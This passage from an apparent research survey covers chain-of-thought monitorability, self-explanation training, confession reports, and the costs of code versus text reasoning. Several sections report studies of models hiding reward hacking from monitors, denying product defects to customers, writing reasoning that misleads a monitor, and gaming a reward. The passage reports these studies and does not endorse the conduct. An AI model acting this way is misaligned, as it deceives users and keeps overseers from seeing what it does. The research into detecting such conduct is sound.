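The explanations also remained a poor guide to which answers to trust. The researchers measured how consistent each explanation was with its answer, and how well that consistency predicted whether the answer was right. They used AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one. It rose from 0.502 to 0.567, where 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

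This kind of truth is also limited because the recording describes only the program, and that is what the model learns to describe. No one checked how the network arrived at its prediction. An overseer who wants to know what a program does can usually run it instead of trusting the model.

### Reasoning that predicts the output

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, use a source of truth that exists for every task, namely what the model goes on to do. Their objective rewards reasoning that is informative about the output. The measure is mutual information, which is how much less uncertain a reader is about the output after seeing the reasoning than after seeing the question alone:

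```
I(A; C | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, C)
```

The mutual information between a model's chain of thought and its output, given the question, is the number of bits by which reading the chain of thought reduces uncertainty about the output. If a customer-support agent admits a product defect half the time and denies it half the time, the uncertainty before reading its reasoning is 1 bit. If the agent always writes that it should be polite and brief, the uncertainty stays at 1 bit, so the mutual information is 0. If the reasoning always reveals whether the agent will deny the defect, no uncertainty is left and the mutual information is 1 bit.

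To turn this into a reward, the researchers sample several pairs of reasoning and output for the same question. They then use the model's own probabilities to compare how likely each output is after its own reasoning with how likely it is, on average, after all the sampled reasoning:

```
r_i = [ log p(A_i | Q, C_i) − log( average over k of p(A_i | Q, C_k) ) ] / length of A_i
```

With four samples, suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after each of the other three. The average is 0.35, so the expression in brackets is log(0.8 / 0.35), or about 0.83. If the probability is 0.8 after all four, the expression is log 1, or 0, because the output's own reasoning makes it no more likely than the other samples' reasoning does.

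No grader reads the text, so training does not tailor the reasoning to a particular grader. The method caps the reward for the most informative reasoning so that training concentrates on the least informative. A penalty discourages the model from changing which outputs it produces after a given piece of reasoning. Without this penalty, the model could earn the reward by giving ordinary phrases private meanings.

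Anwar and colleagues tested the objective on three models whose earlier training had made their reasoning less useful to a monitor. The mildest case was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model that had been trained to keep its reasoning short. On a set of difficult science questions, the new training recovered 56% of the lost monitorability and kept 80% of the savings in length. It recovered less on questions unlike those used in training, including 24% on competition math. These figures depend on a judge model's ratings of how complete and readable the reasoning looked. Simply rewarding longer reasoning was also competitive in this case.

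The ground truth is firmer in the other two cases. One was a small Qwen model that had learned to write programs that pass two visible tests but fail a hidden one, and to keep this out of its reasoning. The other was a support agent that had learned from synthetic documents to deny product defects. Some of those documents described a monitor and a threat to shut down the agent if the monitor detected such reasoning.

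| | Coding model, before | Coding model, after | Support agent, before | Support agent, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated on the tests, or denied a known defect (%) | 86.3 | 26.6 | 55.6 | 24.5 |
| Share of those cases the monitor caught (%) | 1.4 | 37.4 | 39.5 | 93.1 |

Together, the two rows imply that undetected cheating fell from about 85% of the coding model's outputs to about 17%, and undetected denials fell from about 34% of the support agent's replies to about 2%. These gains are large, but the monitor still missed most of the coding model's remaining hacks. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the gains, because when the researchers simply rewarded the coding model for length, the monitor caught 3.9% of its hacks.

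Much of the improvement came from changes in behaviour. The coding model switched to a kind of reasoning that had tended to lead to honest code even before the training, and the share of its programs that passed all three tests rose from 11.2% to 48.6%. The training therefore didn't simply reveal what the old model had been doing. An overseer can't use this method to audit a system already in use without changing the system.

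The training did little harm to capability, and the researchers report that scores on two general benchmarks held steady or improved. The reasoning often got longer, though not on every task. In an earlier draft, Anwar and colleagues describe a basic tension between monitorability and efficient reasoning, and warn that the objective is hard to optimize stably. The objective hasn't yet been extended to agents that take many steps, where scoring the alternatives takes much more computation.

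### Why informative is weaker than faithful

Reasoning can predict an output perfectly without explaining it. A model that writes "I will answer B" and then answers B has removed all uncertainty about its answer but given no reasons for it. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge in their theoretical paper that a rationalization written after the fact, or an excerpt from the answer, can also carry mutual information with the output.

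The objective also doesn't reward the model for disclosing some of the influences that an overseer most wants to know about. If a professor's opinion in the question makes the model choose B every time, the question alone determines the answer. H(A | Q) is then 0, and so is the mutual information, whether or not the model mentions the professor.

Being informative about the output isn't even enough for ordinary monitoring. Let Y be the property the overseer cares about, such as whether a program cheats. If Y depends only on the question and the output, the theoretical paper shows that the information splits in two:

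```
I(A; C | Q) = I(Y; C | Q) + I(A; C | Q, Y)
```

The objective raises the total mutual information, but only the part about Y helps the overseer. The rest could be about variable names. Some mutual information is necessary, because the reasoning can't help a monitor if the total is 0, but it isn't sufficient.

A further problem is that the model's own probabilities define the reward, so text counts as informative even if only the model can interpret it. The researchers looked for this in a task built to encourage it, where a small model had to solve equations such as 32u + 4 = 3044 while making a monitor believe that it would get them wrong. In one of five runs with the mutual-information reward, the model wrote reasoning that the monitor couldn't decode. This run had by far the highest mutual information, but the model also failed at the equations. In three other runs, the model partly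 succeeded at both solving the equations and misleading the monitor, for instance by writing mistakes that it then ignored. Current models seem bad at private codes, but nothing in the objective prevents them.

When the researchers also told GPT-OSS-120B how the reward worked, saying that the evaluator favoured reasoning that made the answer predictable, the share of chains containing the answer at least twice rose from 3.8% to 55.1%. A judge model found open attempts to game the reward in only about 1% of responses. Copying the answer into the reasoning adds little reward if the other samples lead to the same answer, since the reward depends on the difference between them.

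The direct evidence on faithfulness is mixed. Cutting the reasoning short changed the outputs of the coding model and the support agent more after training. The coding model's text also matched its programs more often, whereas before training the model would describe a general solution and then hard-code the test answers. On benchmarks of harmful requests, the monitors' predictions improved, but the reasoning's measured influence on the outcome did not increase. An overseer relying on this training would therefore be trusting that the text contains the relevant information in readable form and that the monitor checks for the right things.

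### Descriptions checked against the network

Researchers can also measure some of what happens inside a model and train it to report the measurements. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) did this for three kinds of question, one of which was what a feature represents. A feature is a direction in the network's internal values that tends to be active on one kind of input, so a feature active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" might represent city names. The researchers fed the feature into the model in place of a word and trained the model to describe it.

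The other questions were about interventions. A model completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France". The researchers replace one of its internal values with the corresponding value from "Rome is the capital of" and record whether the answer changes, for example to "Italy". The model then learns to predict the result. In the last task, they add a line such as "Hint: B" to a multiple-choice question, and the model has to predict what it would answer without the hint. This resembles the planted-hint tests of ordinary reasoning, except that the model's actual answer without the hint is now available as a training target.

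The table shows how often each explainer correctly predicted both whether Qwen3-8B's answer would change and what it would be:

| Explainer | Internal value replaced (%) | Hint removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0 | 8.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0 | 83.4 |

The untrained model predicted that the hint would matter in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had arranged for it to matter in about half. Training evidently got the model to report something it could not, or did not, report before. Qwen's advantage over Llama suggests that Qwen used information about its own internals, since Llama had the same training data. But a model may only need to be similar to another to explain it accurately. On the feature task, an older Llama model described Llama-3.1-8B's features about as well as Llama-3.1-8B did.

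This work includes the most direct test of whether accuracy carries over to cases without labels. After training on labelled features, the model described complete internal states, which have no labels. The researchers scored each description by using it to predict where in a text the state would be active. Predicted and real activity had a correlation of 0.50, compared with 0.39 for a method that copied the description of the most similar labelled feature. For descriptions of the difference between two states, the correlation was 0.32, compared with 0.19 for the copying method. The skill generalized, but descriptions this imprecise are more useful for deciding what to investigate than for drawing conclusions.

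The labels were also imperfect. Another automated method had produced them, and the trained model's descriptions of features scored slightly better on the same measure than the labels it had learned from. An overseer inherits any blind spots in the labeling method.

Li and colleagues trained a copy of the model to explain the unchanged original. The original loses no capability, but the overseer has to trust that the copy still describes it accurately. A developer who updates the original would have to repeat the measurements. The researchers say that in high-stakes uses, people must always check such descriptions against more rigorous methods, and warn that better self-descriptions could make people trust a model too much.

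### Separate reports of wrongdoing

Another approach leaves the reasoning alone and asks for a report after the answer. The model states whether it broke any instructions or took shortcuts, and a grader rewards the report only for being honest. Admitting a fault doesn't reduce the reward for the answer:

```
answer reward = grade(question, answer)
report reward = honesty(report, given what the answer actually did)
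```

In late 2025, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to report on its own behaviour and called the reports confessions. The model often admitted its misbehaviour, and the training made it modestly more honest.

Separating the rewards removes one incentive for a false report, since a model that cheated gains nothing by denying it. But grading the second line still requires knowing what the answer did. In the coding task above, the hidden test would show this, and a grader could check a report such as "I hard-coded the two visible tests" against the program. Without a hidden test or a log, the grader has to judge whether an admission sounds honest, so training rewards plausibility again. A model might also learn to confess to faults it didn't commit, unless the grader penalizes false admissions.

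Training a model to report on its own behaviour should barely reduce its capabilities, because it writes the report after the answer, when the report can no longer disrupt it. The overseer has to trust that developers won't later use the reports to penalize the behaviour they reveal, which would discourage the model from admitting faults. The reports also can't include mistakes that the model failed to notice.

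### Judgements that no program expresses

The case for trained explanations is strongest where the executed steps reveal least about the reasons for a decision. Suppose an insurer's AI agent rejects a burglary claim because it doesn't find the claimant's account credible. The execution record can show which documents the agent retrieved and that it rejected the claim. But no solver can derive "not credible" from those documents, so there is no program to inspect for that judgment. The model's own explanation is the obvious place to start looking for its reasons.

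An overseer can test part of the model's explanation without knowing whether the claimant was truthful, by deleting a neighbour's statement from the file and running the model again to see whether the decision changes. This shows whether the statement influenced the judgement, even when the judgement itself has no checkable answer. A developer could collect many such results and train the model to predict them, as Li and colleagues did with hints. The model could then identify the statements that mattered in a new file without anyone deleting each one in turn.

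This is still mostly unproven. Hints are short, separate lines that are easy to delete, but a real file has influences that nobody can delete cleanly, such as the tone of a letter. Deletion can also mislead. If two neighbours' statements would each be enough to get the claim denied, removing just one changes nothing, and the test wrongly suggests that neither mattered.

Anwar and colleagues tested the mutual-information objective on judgements about everyday ethical disputes. They counted how many chains of thought contained a passage that shifted the probability of the final answer by at least ten percentage points. After training, the share rose from 15% to 18%, or from 24% to 32% when the prompt pushed the model towards one answer. The margins of error overlapped in both cases, and most chains of thought still contained no such passage.

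## Which approach is more accurate, and what does each cost?

Many tasks, unlike judging someone's credibility, suit either code or text, so developers can measure which gives better answers. On competition mathematics, models trained to use code now clearly beat the same models working in text. On other tasks, the advantage is often small, and sometimes using code or search makes the answers worse.

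A fair comparison uses the same model with and without execution. The 2023 Faithful Chain-of-Thought experiments did this, but with a model that wrote only a few lines of reasoning. Today's reasoning models write tens of thousands of tokens and catch some of their own mistakes, which makes written reasoning a much stronger alternative to execution.

### The same model with and without code

In *AgentMath*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of Qwen3-8B-Base, a small open-weight model, on the same 20,000 examples. One version learned from solutions written in text, and the other from solutions in which Python code and its output replaced the heavy calculations. Both then went through reinforcement learning and were tested on AIME, an American math contest with 30 problems a year.

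| | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | Reinforcement-learning steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, after imitation | 57.1 | 49.2 | none |
| Code, after imitation | 60.5 | 53.3 | none |
| Text, after reinforcement learning | 68.7 | 57.5 | about 1,600 |
| Code, after reinforcement learning | 76.2 | 67.5 | about 400 |

On a 30-problem contest, the final gaps amount to about two extra problems in 2024 and three in 2025. The version with code also generated fewer tokens per problem during reinforcement learning, 24,000 to 29,000 compared with 28,000 to 34,000 for the text version.

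However, AgentMath's rewards favour code. A correct answer earns 1, plus a bonus of 0.1 and a further 0.01 for each tool call, up to a limit, so a correct solution with 30 calls earns 1.4. This could teach a model to make calls it doesn't need, but it can't be why code was already ahead after imitation, before any rewards.

That early lead depended on careful preparation of the data. A larger model had inserted the code into the written solutions and, at first, also made up its outputs. A model trained on this raw data scored 35.3% on AIME 2024, far below the text version. Luo and colleagues then fixed the formatting, removed code that didn't run and replaced the invented outputs with real ones, which raised the score to 56.3%. The code version overtook text only after they added examples of debugging, which brought it to 58.6%. It reached 60.5% once they also stopped training the model to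 predict the interpreter's output.

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, tested one trained model both ways. They started from Qwen3-30B-Thinking, which already reasoned well in text, and trained it to alternate between reasoning and short pieces of code. They gave no reward for calling tools, partly because a model might learn to exploit one. These are the percentages of correct answers on five sets of competition problems:

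| | Original model, text | Trained model, text | Trained model, code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 88.8 | 89.2 | 99.2 |
| HMMT 2025 | 75.6 | 81.7 | 92.5 |
| BeyondAIME | 65.9 | 71.0 | 82.5 |
| IMOAnswerBench | 66.1 | 72.3 | 80.3 |
| APEX 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.7 |

The middle column separates the effect of the extra training from that of the interpreter. On BeyondAIME, the training added about 5 points and the interpreter added another 11.5. The same effort spent on text alone might have raised the middle column's scores further.

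Training a model to use tools can also damage its reasoning in text. When Cheng and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model only on solutions that used code, its text-only accuracy on BeyondAIME fell from 54.3% to 34.1%. With no interpreter available, it still wrote programs, invented their outputs and often ran out of space. Adding text-only solutions to the training data raised accuracy to 49.0%.

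A model's gain over its original can overstate the benefit of using code if it includes the effect of reinforcement learning. *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (Li, Tang et al., 2025) reports an 8-point improvement for a 1.5-billion-parameter model across five sets of math problems. The original averaged 48.1%, and the two code-using versions averaged 56.4% and 58.3%. But DeepScaleR, which was trained from the same original with reinforcement learning but no tools, averaged 56.3%. Reinforcement learning could therefore account for most of the 8 points, with code adding two at most.

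The reductions in length look more reliable. Li and colleagues noticed that models often did a calculation by hand before running code, then checked Python's arithmetic by hand. They inserted hints against both habits into 30 solutions and trained a 32-billion-parameter model on those solutions. The model used about 30% fewer tokens, and its average accuracy hardly changed, from 77.5% to 77.8%.

### What good code use looks like

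The usefulness of a code interpreter depends on how well the model reasons about what to run. *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2026) compared three models of similar size on symbolic puzzles. The best, Qwen3-8B, solved 66.5% of them, while the others solved 36.2% and 10.3%. Qwen3-8B checked intermediate results, set subgoals and worked backwards from the target in at least 96% of its responses. It abandoned a failing approach and tried another in 44%, compared with 9% and 7% for the weaker models.

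These models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also trained models to show the same habits. After reinforcement learning, this training raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three sets of math problems from 44.7% to 49.5%, and that of a related coding model from 51.6% to 52.8%. But the score of Qwen3-8B, which already had the habits, fell from 74.0% to 65.6%. The training made its responses shorter and reduced its use of words such as "wait" and "check", which may have disrupted a way of reasoning that already worked.

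Cheng and colleagues give an example of code used badly. Their original model was solving a counting problem with a formula that averages over symmetries. The result had to be a whole number, so getting 75.625 meant that something was wrong. The model then made its only tool call, running a program with the same faulty assumptions. The program returned 75 because it used integer division, which dropped the fraction and hid the one visible sign of the mistake. The correct answer was 88. The trained model ran code throughout its reasoning and got the problem right.

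### Why a loop is cheaper in code

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, offer a general argument for why code helps. Suppose a task requires the same check on every number from 1 to N. A program needs one loop, and its length hardly depends on N. A model that works in text has to write out every check:

```
program:   a tokens
text:      b × N tokens
```

Say the program, the request to run it and its output take 60 tokens in total, and each written check takes 10. These numbers are only illustrative:

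| | N = 10 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Program | 60 tokens | 60 tokens |
| Text | 100 tokens | 100,000 tokens |

The difference hardly matters with ten numbers, and the text has the advantage that a reader can follow each check. With 10,000 numbers, the text exceeds the 96,000 tokens that Luo and colleagues allowed per problem, while the program grows only by the few digits needed to write N.

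Lin and Xu turn this into a theorem about what a model can do with a budget of B tokens. A strategy is feasible if the model has some chance of writing out a solution that uses it within the budget:

```
feasible:  there is a solution y using the strategy
           with p(y | question) > 0 and cost(y) ≤ B
```

A model with tools can use any strategy that is feasible in text, since it doesn't have to use the tools. For any fixed budget, some N is large enough that the loop fits and the written version doesn't. The model with tools therefore has strictly more feasible strategies.

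They also prove a version that doesn't depend on length. In this version, a black box assigns each input a fixed random string of m bits. A model that can query the box gets the string immediately. A model without access has to guess, however much reasoning it writes out, and its chance of being right is 2^−m, which is less than one in a million for 20 bits.

The loop argument rests on several assumptions:

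- The text has to follow the same method as the program. Adding the numbers from 1 to 10,000 takes 10,000 steps in a loop, but a model that knows the formula N(N + 1)/2 needs one line.
- The model can't do many checks at once inside the network without writing them down.
- The check can be written as code. If it is "does this letter sound sincere?", the model has to read all N letters itself.
- The program prints a short result. If it prints a line for every number, the cost grows with N again, because tool output counts towards the budget.
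- The program works, or takes only a few attempts to fix.

Tokens also don't measure the interpreter's own work, so a loop that is cheap to write may still take years to run.

The theorem concerns what a model could do, but having a tool can change what it does. When Cheng and colleagues offered the original Qwen3-30B-Thinking a Python tool, its accuracy on BeyondAIME fell from 66.0% to 58.0%, although it made almost no calls. The model could have ignored the tool and reasoned as before, but the offer alone seems to have disrupted its reasoning. An execution record of those runs would have been nearly empty, even though the system had a code interpreter.

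### Where execution adds little or does harm

The advantage shrinks when the text-only model is strong. Luo and colleagues' largest code-using model, with 235 billion parameters, scored 93.4% on AIME 2024 and 90.8% on AIME 2025, while a text-only reasoning model from the same family scored 94.2% and 92.3%. The comparison is a little unfair to code, because the researchers lacked the resources to run reinforcement learning on their largest model, but it shows that text can do equally well on these problems.

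These contests are also too easy to separate today's best systems. Cheng and colleagues ran each AIME 2025 problem eight times, and their fairly small model got 238 of 240 answers right, or 99.2%. A model that scores 98% in text can gain at most two points from code. The harder sets in their table are more informative, at least for models of that size.

The same pattern appears in a different task. *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?* (2026) tested whether agents could identify which functions in a codebase needed changing. All the agents could search the code for text, and some also had tools that return information about its structure. The structural tools raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 11.4% to 21.4%, but a 32-billion-parameter model's score rose only from 28.9% to 31.4%. Control tools that returned random output did not reproduce the gains and made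 two of the small models worse, so the benefit came from the information rather than from calling a tool.

Results are weaker for questions about images, which code can rarely settle. *ReVision* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested a large model, Qwen3.5-397B, on 11,572 such questions from six collections, with and without web search and Python. With the tools, accuracy rose from 57.8% to 60.1%. The model got 9.7% of the questions right without tools and wrong with them, so it must have gone from wrong to right on about 12%. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, since a model's answers vary from run to run, but the paper also describes a case in which retrieved material led the model to abandon a correct reading of the picture.

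Search improved accuracy on one factual benchmark but not on another. On VisualSimpleQA, which tests knowledge of facts about things shown in images, tools raised accuracy from 55.2% to 65.6%. On WorldVQA, which also tests factual knowledge, accuracy stayed at 36.3%. Search can help only if the model searches for the right thing, so a model that misidentifies a building will retrieve accurate facts about the wrong one.

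Pan and colleagues improved on this by letting the model call itself, without tools, to re-examine the image and compare the image with what it had already found. This raised accuracy to 64.7% and used only about 5% more reasoning tokens than ordinary tool use. The best results on these questions therefore came from adding more reasoning in text to a system that already had tools.

*With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) examined whether agents that work with images and text solve problems because of their tools or would have solved them anyway. On several benchmarks, including some on charts and math, a text-only model trained on data from the same source did at least as well as the agents. Few problems were solved only with tools, and many tool calls only confirmed what the model had already worked out.

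Training often encourages unnecessary tool calls. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) finds that models are poor at identifying which questions they can answer without tools, and that rewards based only on the final answer do nothing to discourage unnecessary calls. Training a model to identify these questions cut tool use by 82.8% and slightly improved accuracy. Unnecessary calls give auditors a longer execution record but no more evidence about how the model reached its answer.

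These experiments offer almost no guidance on tasks with no formal counterpart, such as judging whether a claimant is credible, because every experiment needs an answer key. The closest evidence is the 2023 result on StrategyQA, where translating general-knowledge questions into a logical language lowered accuracy.

### Computing time and delay

Code usually reduces the number of tokens a model writes, but that isn't the same as reducing the cost. Su, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, point out two expenses that token counts miss. While a tool runs, the server may discard the stored results of everything the model has read, and then has to process the whole text again. Tool output also makes the text longer, which makes every later token slower to produce. They estimate the total like this:

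```
cost = sum over turns of ( L + γ × L × D )
```

L is the length of the text at the start of a turn, and D is the number of tokens the model then writes. γ depends on the model and the hardware, and is about 0.002 for Qwen3-32B. The unit of measurement is the cost of reading one token.

If a model answers a 1,000-token question in one turn of 4,000 tokens, the cost is 1,000 + 0.002 × 1,000 × 4,000 = 9,000. If it instead makes four searches, each returning 5,000 tokens, and writes 400 tokens in each of five turns, it writes half as much, but the text length L grows from 1,000 to 22,600 and the total cost is about 106,000. The formula understates the single-turn cost because it ignores how the text grows within a turn. Using the average length raises that cost to 25,000, which is still less than a quarter of the cost with searches.

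In a test with DeepSeek-V3.2, this measure correlated at 0.93 with actual running time, while the number of tokens written correlated negatively. Models with similar accuracy could differ on the measure by a factor of ten or more. It leaves out the time spent waiting for the tool, which can be considerable. Luo and colleagues cut the average delay per tool call during training from 175 seconds to 1.2 seconds by spreading the work across a cluster of machines.

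Such delays also mean that AgentMath's saving in training steps may not save time. With the improved system, 100 steps took 22 hours, so 400 steps would take about 88 hours. Code saves time only if one of its steps takes less than four times as long as a text step.

Long reasoning takes more computation and can lower accuracy. Su and colleagues compared two versions of Qwen3-235B, both with tools, one of which reasons at length before acting. On AIME 2025, the longer reasoning raised accuracy by 16.7 points and used 1.8 times the computation. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it lowered accuracy by 3.4 points and used 4.2 times the computation.

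### Upkeep and reviewers' time

Someone also has to build and maintain the tools. Su and colleagues found that the research agent Tongyi DeepResearch failed when its search tool was renamed from "search" to "google_search_tool", because it had learned one exact format. In the same experiments, the older Qwen-2.5 models tended to be less accurate at math when given Python. In one example, the model's program didn't print its result, so the model got nothing back. A system without tools avoids these failures, but developers still have to pay to train the model to reason well in text.

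Little data exists on how long people take to review either kind of evidence, but the lengths give a rough idea. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one of AgentMath's longer text solutions, at 34,000 tokens, would take about an hour and 40 minutes to read. The equivalent with code, at 29,000 tokens, would take about 15 minutes less. Checking the mathematics would take much longer than reading it. Code saves a reviewer far more time when software can rerun it and the reviewer needs to read only the program.

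### A higher score is not an easier audit

All the accuracy figures above measure whether the final answer matches a key. They are weak evidence of whether anyone could audit how the model reached that answer, because a correct answer need not depend on the text or tool results that precede it.

In competition mathematics, the answer often doesn't seem to come directly from a tool call. Cheng and colleagues classified their model's uses of code and found that it used code more often for exploration than for precise arithmetic. It might compute the first few cases of a problem and generalize from the pattern. The execution record would confirm those cases, but the model would still make the step to the general answer in written text rather than code.

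The table below gives results by task type. The accuracy figures compare the same model without and with the tools, and the last column gives the cost that matters most for each task.

| Type of task | Accuracy without → with tools (%) | Main cost of using tools | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition math, model trained to use code | 71.0 → 82.5 (BeyondAIME) | Training data and machines to run the code | Cheng and colleagues |
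| Competition math, model merely offered code | 66.0 → 58.0 (BeyondAIME) | Lost accuracy, with almost no calls made | Cheng and colleagues |
| The same simple check on thousands of items | Not measured; text may not fit the budget | Writing and testing one program | Lin and Xu |
| Finding the code to change, small model | 11.4 → 21.4 (both with text search) | Building and maintaining the search tools | *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?* |
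| Finding the code to change, larger model | 28.9 → 31.4 (both with text search) | The same tools, for a smaller gain | *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?* |
| Facts about images, where search helps | 55.2 → 65.6 (VisualSimpleQA) | Processing long search results | Pan and colleagues |
| Facts about images, where it doesn't | 36.3 → 36.3 (WorldVQA) | The same processing, for no gain | Pan and colleagues |
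| Judgements with no formal counterpart | Not measured; no answer key | Reviewers' time, since someone must still read the reasons | None |

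## How do errors spread from one step to the next?

The accuracy of a long task depends on how often single steps go wrong and on what a wrong step does to the ones after it. The usual starting point is a model that keeps the second part as simple as possible. Suppose a chain has n written steps, each step is right with probability p regardless of the others, and one wrong step ruins the answer. Then:

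```
P(all steps right) = p^n
```

If each step is right 99% of the time, a chain of 100 steps comes out entirely right 37% of the time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the figure is below half at 69 steps. If a checker catches 90% of the errors and a retry always corrects them, each step is right 99.9% of the time, and all 100 are right 90% of the time.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to give the longest task that a model completes with probability s:

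```
H = ln(s) / ln(p)
```

If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the task length H that gives a 50% chance of success is 69 steps. At 99.9%, it is 693 steps. An improvement that would hardly show on a test of single steps therefore lets a system complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

Errors spread differently in a program, because the model translates the task once and the interpreter adds almost no error after that. If the translation is right 95% of the time, a loop is right 95% of the time whether it runs for 100 steps or 10,000. But one translation mistake can make every result wrong. Suppose the task is to add tax to 100 invoices. A model that works in text with 99% accuracy gets about one invoice wrong, and an auditor who checks a single invoice at random will probably miss it. A program with the wrong tax rate gets all 100 wrong, so any invoice the auditor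 checks will reveal the mistake.

### Where the simple model fails

Steps differ in how much depends on them. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that only 5 to 10% of the tokens in a long text depend on distant context, while the rest become more predictable as the text grows. It replaces the single error rate with two:

```
P(right) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)
```

If each of a text's 1,000 tokens has a 1% chance of being wrong, the whole text has a 0.004% chance of being right. If only 50 key tokens carry that risk, the chance rises to 61%.

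An error can also shrink or grow as it passes from step to step. Cai and colleagues describe this with an equation that, for a single number, looks like this:

```
next error = J × current error + new error
```

A running total has J = 1, so a mistake of 8 stays at 8. With J = 0.5, it shrinks to 0.25 after five steps, and with J = 1.5, it grows to about 61. Cai and colleagues offer this only as a way of thinking about errors, since most reasoning isn't numerical.

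Models can also correct their own errors, which p^n ignores, but they often don't. In *ReflectPO* (2026), a judge model examined runs by a small agent, Qwen3-8B, on two benchmarks. It found errors in 79% of the runs on one and 96% on the other, and the agent later recovered from only about 19% of the faulty steps. If a model fixed 19% of its errors in the 100-step example, rather than 90%, its chance of success would rise from 37% to only 44%.

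Stronger models don't necessarily correct a larger share of their errors. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, cites a comparison in which GPT-3.5 started with 66% accuracy and corrected 26.8% of its own errors, while the strongest model started with 94% and corrected 16.7%. The most likely reason is that the strongest model's few errors were the hard ones.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

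Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model's own errors make later errors more likely. Their task needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns each five-letter word a number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

Without written reasoning, all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. Accuracy fell as the turns went on even when the researchers checked each addition against the total the model had just given, so that earlier mistakes didn't count again.

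To test whether earlier errors cause later ones, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the model became. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after an error-free history, so length alone was not a problem for them, but they still got worse when the history contained errors. The researchers call this self-conditioning. Their explanation is that a model trained to produce the likeliest continuation tends to continue a text full of errors with more errors.

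Prompting models to write a chain of thought did not remove the effect. It disappeared only in Qwen3 models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Their accuracy at turn 100 was about the same whether the earlier answers were all right or all wrong, possibly because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. For models without reasoning, hiding all but the most recent turns helped, though that works only when the older turns don't matter. Asking models to recheck the total had mixed results. Some ran out of space sooner, and others made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

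The researchers then gave reasoning models many words at once and recorded the longest list each could add up with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 reached 2,176 words and Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432. Under the simple model, this corresponds to about 99.99% and 99.95% accuracy per step. Both 2025 models have since had several successors, so the lengths are out of date, but the comparison still shows how much a tiny difference in accuracy per step can matter.

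It is less clear how well this carries over to real agents. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of them resembled self-conditioning, though they admit this judgement is subjective. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) measured ten models over 23,392 attempts at tasks of different lengths. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the short tasks. On tasks about four times as long, the simple model predicts a success rate of 0.758^4, or 33%, but Qwen3 30B completed only 22.2%. The paper takes such gaps as a sign that agents persist in their errors.

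The average across all ten models, however, fell less than the same formula predicts. It dropped from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, where the formula would give about 34%, and was 52.1% on the longest. Some agents evidently do worse than independence predicts and others do better, perhaps because they recover from errors or because longer tasks contain many easy steps.

Long runs are also harder to audit. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested how well models could find the first wrong step in an agent's run. Their accuracy was 11 to 22 points lower on the longest quarter of the runs.

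### The dispute over the Towers of Hanoi

Much of the argument about long chains in 2025 concerned one puzzle, the Towers of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg for intermediate moves. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. With n disks the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, so 5 disks take 31 moves and 8 disks take 255.

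In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) had reasoning models write out every move in a set of puzzles and checked the moves with a simulator. They ran 25 attempts per puzzle size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with 5 disks, but its accuracy collapsed at around 8. Putting the solution method in the prompt made no difference. Near the point of collapse, models also wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. The researchers concluded that such models may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

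Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, blames the models' failures on the experiment's design. At 10 tokens per move, the 64,000-token limit leaves room for the 12-disk solution but not the 13-disk one. The limit can't explain failures at 8 disks, where the solution needs only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse came well before the limit. Lawsen suggests instead that models cut long lists short by choice, and quotes one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". Another puzzle in the study had no solution at its larger sizes, a flaw that *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also criticizes.

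Lawsen then asked four models to write a Lua program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Accuracy was very high, though there were too few trials for a precise figure, and the answers took fewer than 5,000 tokens. A correct program prints all 32,767 moves, so the model doesn't have to write them itself.

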